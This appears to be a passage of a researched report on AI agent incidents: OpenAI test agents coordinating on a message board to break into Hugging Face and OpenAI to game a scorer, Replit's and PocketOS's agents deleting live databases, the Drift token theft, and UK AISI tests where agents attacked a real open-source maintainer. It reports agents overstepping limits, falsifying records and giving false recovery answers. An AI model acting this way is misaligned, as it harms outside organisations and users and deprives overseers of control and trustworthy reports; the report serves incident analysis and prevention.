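The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. The monitoring had worked. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to reach further into the network. They let the test continue, and two weeks later the agents got into Hugging Face.

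In early July, OpenAI closed the route that the agents had used before, but it didn't establish that the environment was isolated. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, after the rebuild. About 35 hours later, just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent got through by another route. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

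### How 700 agents joined one attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks from 7 July, some with enough budget to run for days. Roughly 1,200 of them found a new message board in the rebuilt package service. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents that later joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't solve. OpenAI's internal tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that might otherwise have tried a few tricks and stopped could now divide up the work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others, close to the end of their budgets, agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their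 own tasks but might help the group.

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack, and the share soon rose above 90%. Multiplying the number of runs by the attempt rate of an agent working alone would have badly underestimated how many took part, because one agent's success changed what hundreds of others tried.

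The agents exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its production servers, taken production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

OpenAI's agents also used other organisations' systems in the attack. They took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, had left accessible without a login, and used it as a base. Modal said that its own platform wasn't compromised. The agents also stored stolen material in an outside account whose credentials were already public. Tests of OpenAI's sandboxes and Hugging Face's servers would not have covered the open application or the exposed credentials.

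### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, when its system for sorting security alerts with a language model connected several signals that together pointed to a break-in. The worst of the attack fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

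Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July when it locked out the remaining agents. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped by then because a large group of runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why those runs ended.

On 16 July Hugging Face published its account and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company still didn't know which model had carried out the attack. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own computers. Safeguards had therefore slowed the defenders' analysis of an attack by agents whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial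 models.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, its monitoring tool flagged an attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible, as *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also recounts.

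OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, one day after making the connection. In the Medicare case it took 29 days to send an email. But OpenAI was slow to discover the problem. Its agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert of 19 July, which came only because agents had started attacking OpenAI itself. Without that alert, Hugging Face might have had to trace the attack to OpenAI on its own.

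Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The lack of malicious intent may matter to the police, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the repair or whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying the agent had inferred that the site might host ExploitGym's solutions. OpenAI also describes agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but think most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

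Their case is persuasive, because the agents already had the answers. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, that within four hours the agents had a general method for working out the flag for any task. However, they had concluded from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool it and hoped that Hugging Face held clues. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without attacking anyone.

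Wijk and colleagues also used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap heavily, so the exact split is unreliable. The distinction still matters for prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet might remove the motive for agents seeking only answers, but it wouldn't help against agents trying to understand the scorer.

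The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another observed that the exploit was outside the intended scope but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because that would be social engineering.

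None of the agents in the records told a human. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

### What each investigator could see

No single investigator had the whole picture.

| Investigator | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems and more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents | At first, which model was attacking or who was running it |
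| OpenAI | The agents' reasoning, its own infrastructure and the models' training history | Hugging Face's side, except through the agents' records and what Hugging Face shared |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and most of the messages between agents | OpenAI's infrastructure directly, the main model in operation, and the later attack on OpenAI |

Hugging Face reconstructed the sequence of events from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, according to a passage skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. From the logs, Hugging Face could tell what the agent did and roughly what it was looking for, but could not see the agent's reasoning or the instructions OpenAI had given it.

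The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded whether its safeguards had worked, how far the compromise went, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) also points out that the period they examined was short.

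They needed the free access because nobody could read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, although it was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified small parts of the record, apparently to test ways of deceiving the scorer.

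These limits weaken the more detailed claims, such as the division of motives. The main findings are better supported because Hugging Face and OpenAI independently hold matching evidence of the intrusion. The explanation for the behaviour still comes mostly from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent inquiries that can trace an incident to particular training runs, and accepts that these could take weeks or months.

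### Other companies' tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Meta disclosed a test incident in August. In September, Google confirmed that its AI had entered three companies during a test in May, so roughly four months passed before the public confirmation. Ten days separated the first leak of internal data at Hugging Face from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI was answering a victim that had already gone public. (Public disclosure can also come after a private warning, so these intervals don't show how long the affected organisations waited.)

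Some developers hire contractors, such as Irregular, to run security tests on AI models. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

When a developer uses a contractor for a test, the two companies can easily leave the agent without proper isolation. The contractor may build the environment and assume that the developer will restrict the agent, while the developer assumes that the environment is sealed. The developer knows more about what the agent can do, and the contractor knows more about the network, so one of them has to confirm before the run that the environment can contain the agent. The contract should specify which company is responsible for this check. An organisation that the agent might break into isn't a party to the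 contract and can't ask for the check.

### How many more there are

After July, OpenAI searched about 50 petabytes of old logs for similar behaviour. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations, though not all of them had necessarily been breached. A notification may mean that an agent used an exposed password, tried to get in and failed, or got in and took data.

The publicly confirmed cases include Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure and the three companies in Google's. The other notifications are better treated as under review until OpenAI or the recipient says what the agent did. There can also be more attempts than notifications. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made it better at finding this behaviour in old runs, so it may find more cases as its searches improve.

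### Whether misconfiguration explains the breaches

Misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach a real company from a test. It explains OpenAI's case less well than the others, because the agents there used flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. However, OpenAI did design the setup that gave isolated agents a shared service with outside access.

The explanation could also partly excuse the agent. If a developer tells an agent to attack a simulated company and accidentally connects it to a real one, the agent may be unable to tell the difference. Whoever left the connection open would then deserve most of the blame. But Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an OpenAI agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

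OpenAI later ran an experiment that comes close to separating the effect of what models can reach from the effect of how they behave. It gave models ExploitGym tasks again and measured how often they compromised infrastructure outside the task. When OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the lighter instructions it uses in research. Those changes should have made little difference if misconfiguration alone explained the breaches.

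The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its public products are safer. Even a hundredfold improvement might not have prevented this attack. If it applied evenly, about 7 of the 700 participants would remain, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way in. But an agent acting alone would probably have done much less damage.

Training before the test also contributed to the conduct, because OpenAI's systems had rewarded some agents for getting around limits. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and received its reward. Such behaviour became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the main model. A better-configured sandbox in July would have contained this tendency but not removed it.

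### Checks before and during a run

A test environment is a connected system, so its security needs checking before each run. Besides the usual penetration test, someone has to test whether an agent inside could get out using all the services and logins it will have during the run.

A successful security check can become outdated because agents can change the environment while they work in it. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the package service.

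OpenAI's changes suggest four checks.

| Check | The problem in July | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|---|
| Verified network isolation | A permitted service led to the internet | Two independent layers of network controls, fewer shared services, and regular attacks on its own environment |
| Live monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding, with less attention to research runs | Software that examines reasoning and actions, with a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes |
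| A stop procedure | Staff let the run continue after the June alert | Staff should pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false |
| A contact route to outsiders | Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the first leak of internal data | A protocol for deciding who notifies affected organisations |

OpenAI is still developing some of these measures, including tools to halt every run of a particular test at once and a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers an alert. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but another alert might have achieved little under the old procedure, since staff had already received one in June. The new rule on pausing is probably the more important change, because the June alert was clearly not a false alarm.

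Response speed also matters. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's storage and took full control of one of its servers. A 30-minute limit on response time would have given the agents much less time.

Checking whether the tasks can be solved would also take little effort. Removing the impossible ones would have given the agents much less reason to look for another way to complete them. But people also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work, usually by accident, so a developer still needs to test how its agents respond to them, in an environment it has already verified is isolated.

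## Failures inside organisations: Replit's deleted database and Salesloft Drift's stolen access tokens

The agents in the AI companies' tests broke into strangers' systems, but a business that uses an agent for everyday work has more reason to worry about its own records. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to stop making changes. The next month, thieves copied customer records from hundreds of companies by using the access those companies had given to Drift, a website chatbot, though the chatbot itself had not malfunctioned.

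### A freeze that was only an instruction

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in plain language, which is known as vibe coding. Its agent writes the code, and Replit hosts the finished app and its database. Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent over a week using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. He then declared a freeze, which prohibited anyone, including the agent, from changing the code or the live system.

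According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite receiving eleven warnings in capital letters. When some of its database queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day. When he questioned the agent, it responded that it had run commands without permission, according to Fortune (2025).

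The agent could delete live data because Replit used one database for both testing and the published app. Developers normally test on a separate development database, whose records can be safely damaged or deleted, and let few people or programs change the live (or production) database that users depend on. SaaStr accepts part of the blame for not imagining that Replit had combined the two. It also says that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze, so the eleven warnings depended entirely on the agent's compliance.

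The loss was smaller than some headlines implied. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin called the app a demo, although the deleted records were real, and said he had lost about 100 hours of work.

### False statements about recovery

Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back. It falsely told him that he couldn't roll the app back to an earlier saved state and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore. Reports differ on who restored the data. The Weekly Swarm reports that Lemkin did it himself, while the article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit did.

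Lemkin called the agent's answers lies. A simpler explanation for its answer about rollback is that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and language models often answer confidently when they lack information. This doesn't explain the reports and user data that the agent had made up, which Lemkin thought were worse than the deletion, according to SFist (2025).

Whatever its cause, the agent's false answer could have done more harm than the deletion. Replit's system could restore the data, but the false answer made it less likely that anyone would try. SaaStr says this nearly prevented the recovery.

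Lemkin could have checked Replit's quick-start guide, which, as The Stack points out, already described the rollback feature and mentioned that it covered database changes. But a person who chooses vibe coding because he isn't a developer will naturally ask the agent instead. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber gives businesses stricter advice, which is to log every action somewhere the agent can't alter and to check results against those logs instead of the agent's summary.

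### Replit's changes

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within 72 hours, by SaaStr's count, he had announced separate development and live databases, better restore tools, access to Replit's documentation for the agent, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. According to heise online, Replit had already started separating the databases when Masad replied to Lemkin. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta feature at first.

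Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. The planning mode helps only if the user remembers to turn it on, and SaaStr doubts that it is a real freeze.

The separation between the development and live databases is also incomplete. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits the development database, but when the user publishes the app, Replit applies any structural changes to the live database too, including deleted columns and tables. The agent can therefore no longer wipe live records during a session, but a table it deletes during development could still disappear from the live database the next time the app is published. A person has to start the publication, which is a safeguard if that person reads and understands the list of changes.

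### What an access token is

An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a system instead of a username and password. Like a hotel key card, it works for anyone who holds it.

Suppose a company keeps its customer records with the software provider Salesforce and wants its website chatbot to add enquiries to them. An administrator signs in to Salesforce once and approves a list of things the chatbot may do. Salesforce then issues an access token to the chatbot's supplier. The chatbot sends this token with every request, and Salesforce checks that it is valid and covers the request. Such a connection between two products is called an integration, and OAuth is the usual standard for setting one up. Many integrations also have a refresh token, which the supplier can use to get new access tokens when old ones expire, so the connection can last for months without anyone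 signing in again.

A thief who copies the token can do whatever the chatbot could do, and the thief's requests look the same to Salesforce as the chatbot's. The administrator's strong password and the code sent to her phone don't help, because she completed those checks when she set up the integration.

The supplier has to store the tokens, because the chatbot must work at night when no administrator is there to sign in. A supplier with 700 customers holds tokens for 700 sets of customer records. An attacker who breaks into the supplier can steal all of these tokens at once, instead of having to break into each customer's systems separately.

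### The Drift thefts

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. According to a company notice quoted by SecurityWeek, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, from March to June 2025, and later reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that nobody yet knew how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

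In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant report that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The exports ran from 8 August until at least 18 August, and the thieves searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

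Salesloft initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 27 August it confirmed that every Drift integration might be affected, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025). Google confirmed the next day that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that Salesloft took Drift offline in early September to review its security.

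The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but only 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact by early September. Those 22 are a minimum for how many companies lost something, while Google's figure is a better guide to how many were exposed. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) and Cloudflare's notice both put the number affected in the hundreds.

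### One customer's experience

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. Its notice (Cloudflare, 2025) describes the theft in more detail than any other customer has. The thieves entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how it was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its support tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare's investigators reconstructed the theft from other logs.

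Cloudflare's response began only when Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August, 11 days after the thieves first got in and three days after Salesloft had cancelled the tokens. Elastic, another software company, says nobody notified it. It checked its systems after the news broke and found that the thieves might have been able to read one email account through Drift.

The tickets contained further secrets, because customers sometimes paste keys or passwords into a request for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen text, saw no sign of misuse, and replaced them all. It couldn't replace its customers' keys to other companies' systems, so on 2 September it told those customers, some of whom may never have heard of Drift, to replace them.

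That kind of access seems excessive for a chatbot meant to help visitors get in touch, though Cloudflare doesn't say exactly what permissions it had granted. Cloudflare now recommends giving integrations the least access they need, accepting their tokens only from expected internet addresses, and watching for large exports. The address rule would probably have stopped this theft, unless the thieves could have worked from inside Drift's own systems.

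### What separate assessments would have caught

Assessing only the agent's behaviour, or only the security of the systems, would have given an incomplete picture of the Replit case. In the Drift case, an assessor who looked only at the agent's behaviour would have had nothing to find.

| Case | Assessor of agent conduct | Assessor of system security |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, likely to catch | Changes made during a freeze, invented data and false answers | An agent that can write to live data, and no way to enforce a freeze |
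| Replit, likely to miss | The shared database, and the fact that a backup existed | An agent that discourages its user from restoring the backup |
| Drift, likely to catch | Nothing, because the chatbot behaved normally | Salesloft's store of tokens, the amount of data a token could reach, and secrets in support tickets |
| Drift, likely to miss | The whole theft | Salesloft's weaknesses, if the assessor examined only the customer or only Salesforce |

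An assessor of conduct could also have missed the risk that Replit's agent would delete the database. The agent did so after many days of work, when its queries unexpectedly returned nothing, and a set of ten-minute tasks with a healthy database wouldn't recreate those conditions. A security assessor would have had an easier job, because they could see from the setup that the agent was able to delete live records, whether or not it ever tried.

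Replit's working rollback might earn it some credit in a security assessment, but less if the customer had to learn about the rollback from an agent that didn't know it existed. To check this, someone would have to delete a test database, ask the agent for help and see whether the user gets the data back.

For Drift, the scope of the security assessment matters more than its quality. Salesforce's platform had no relevant flaw, so even an excellent test would have passed it. A test of Cloudflare's account could have revealed how much a stolen token would expose, but not that an attacker was inside Salesloft's systems. Only Salesloft could have commissioned a test of the systems where it stored the tokens.

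### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An incident at PocketOS in April 2026 involved both an agent that exceeded its task and an access token with too many permissions. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted a first-hand account, and Railway, which hosted the company's database, published its own.

On 24 April (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the product for testing changes. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a Railway token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

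The backups appeared to be gone as well, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April.

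PocketOS had a test environment separate from its live one, which Replit had lacked. The separation failed because the agent could access a token that worked in both. An assessor therefore needs to check that separate databases exist and also search everything the agent can read for logins that work in the live environment.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could delete data. He also complains that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane was wrong about the limits, but his complaint is partly justified because they mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing live web addresses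 could apparently still have deleted live data. The Daily WTF fairly asks why PocketOS had left the token in its files.

Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which lets software send commands directly, deleted volumes at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. It has also delayed the deletion of backups, which had only looked unavailable to the customer. As with Replit, the data could still be restored when the customer believed it was lost.

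When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation after the event will write a plausible one. Crane treats it as a confession, but Railway's record of the request is much better evidence of what happened. One rule the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover sending a hosting company a request to delete a database. A written instruction can always have such a gap, which is why Crane wants the limits built into tokens and the systems themselves.

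A breach similar to Drift's occurred in April 2026. Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites, traced it to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. An attacker who had compromised Context.ai took over the employee's Google work account and eventually read settings in which some Vercel customers kept passwords and keys. Context.ai, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), says that Vercel wasn't its customer, but that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings seem to have permitted. Cloudflare's security staff could have kept a record of the Drift integration because the company had chosen Drift, but an employee can create an integration in a minute without telling security staff.

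### Who controlled what

| Party | Replit | Drift | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent supplier | Replit built the agent and decided which database it used | Salesloft ran the chatbot and stored the tokens | Cursor supplied the agent and Anthropic its model |
| Deployer | Lemkin set the task and declared the freeze | Each customer chose Drift and approved its access | PocketOS set the task and kept the token in its files |
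| Security team | SaaStr describes building the app without a developer | Each customer's team could limit and monitor the integration | Crane mentions none and handled the response himself |
| System owner | Replit hosted the database | Salesforce ran the platform, and each customer controlled its own account | Railway hosted the database and set the rules for deletion |

Evgeny Zaretskov, a security chief quoted by ITPro, argues that a company remains accountable for its agent because it chose the agent, connected it and decided how much authority to give it. This fits Cloudflare, which accepted accountability without being asked and apologised for its choice of tools. The argument fits Lemkin poorly because, although he chose the agent, Replit had already decided that it would work on the live database and gave him no setting to change that. The AI Incident Database lists Replit as both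 developer and deployer, which seems right, since Replit made the decision about access that a deployer would normally make.

At PocketOS, the deployer and the system owner could each have prevented the loss. Crane could have deleted the token or kept a recent backup elsewhere. Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to every deletion, which protects all its customers, including those who have never thought about tokens. Cursor's responsibility is harder to judge from Crane's account alone, but a coding agent that meets a login problem in a test environment should stop and ask before using a password it finds.

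The Drift customers had less power to prevent the theft, because they couldn't inspect Salesloft's GitHub account. They could still limit how much data each token could access and keep a list of integrations so they could cancel one quickly. In many companies, sales or marketing staff choose a chatbot but the security team has to limit its access, so somebody needs to tell the security team before an administrator approves it. Singapore's framework for agents, which a later section covers, divides such duties between teams in advance.

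## British government tests of what agents do when systems are open to them

Incident reports describe the runs that went wrong but often leave out how many went as intended, so readers can't tell from them how often agents go out of scope. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published two studies that count both kinds of run. In the first, in July 2026, agents targeted real people and organisations, although AISI had asked them only to attack a simulated network. The second, in September, took place entirely in simulation.

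### 122 runs with the internet on

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. Like OpenAI in its ExploitGym tests, AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

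An action counted as unsanctioned if it went beyond the scope of the test. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, AISI intended the boundary to be the edge of the simulated network, and agents weren't supposed to interact with systems outside it. But AISI hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. Even downloading a tool involves an outside system, so it is arguable whether some minor actions were unsanctioned, but the worst ones, which included sending malicious files to real people, clearly were.

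AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

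The overall 8.2% depends heavily on the mix of models, because Mythos 5 accounted for over a third of the runs. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each had kept its own rate, the overall figure would have been about 3.4%. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals indicate.

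These figures aren't rates for ordinary use, because few businesses ask an agent to break into a network with the developer's filters off. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task within scope. This mistake can't fully explain the results, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### The maintainer who refused

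In the most serious run, an agent on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. This is a supply-chain attack because it tampers with something that other software depends on. The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had to approve the code before it could be added. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public was also suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm.

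The agent behaved badly, but the system it was trying to change was secure enough to stop it. To refuse the change, the maintainer didn't need to know that an AI agent had written the code or that a British test was under way, because reviewing proposed changes also protects the project from human attackers. But one refusal doesn't show how many maintainers would have refused. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

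AISI's own defences were slower to catch the unsanctioned behaviour, which began on 25 July. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

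AISI, the deployer here, acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

### How much was the setup's fault

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. In its public response, which Shivam quotes in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, Anthropic also emphasised that the models' normal safeguards had been removed.

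The setup made the attack possible, but the choice of model also greatly affected how likely it was. Anthropic later replayed the run from a point in its record. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" belonging to the test. To find out whether it had been mistaken, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) resumed the task in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it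 still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

With enough of those edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked separately whether the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, so an assessor who only questioned the model would have got reassuring answers. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments were always for carrying on. They suspect the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to test that.

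### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the July behaviour before the model's release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. AISI ran each scenario five times. The agent could not reach anything outside the test, because another model, usually Claude Opus 5, generated the response to every command, including the websites and the maintainers' replies. OpenAI's cyber filters were again turned off.

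GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 did so in none of its runs, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the agent was still trying, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

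The original instructions listed the networks that were in scope, and the internet wasn't among them. AISI then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A deployer could easily add that sentence and would be foolish not to. But a complete attack in 8% of runs is still far too many for an agent with access to anything valuable.

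In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Requiring an agent to ask before acting is therefore of little use unless a person is available to refuse the request.

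### OpenAI's position

OpenAI launched Astra in early September, before AISI published its report, and described the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by Socket, a software security company. AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting the outside findings, although the longer safety document published with the model describes them.

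Both results could be correct. AISI wrote its scenarios to draw out one kind of behaviour, in an exercise where the permitted routes had failed. OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. A deployer whose agents do office work might reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's results, but OpenAI was testing its own product. The effect of AISI's extra sentence gives deployers good reason to test with their own instructions before relying on either ranking.

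The public version of Astra also has protections that AISI's test left out. OpenAI lists training to refuse harmful requests, software that looks for dangerous activity, and later detection of abuse. Souly and colleagues agree that the filters they switched off would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. AISI therefore measured the 29.2% without a major part of the product.

### What a conduct score leaves out

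Tests like these can show that a model will go out of scope under some conditions, and that its instructions affect how often it does. They don't show what would happen at a particular company, partly because they don't include that company's permissions and defenders. In the September test, a model made up what each website allowed and how each maintainer responded. A real login might have blocked the attack at the first step, or given the agent a much easier route.

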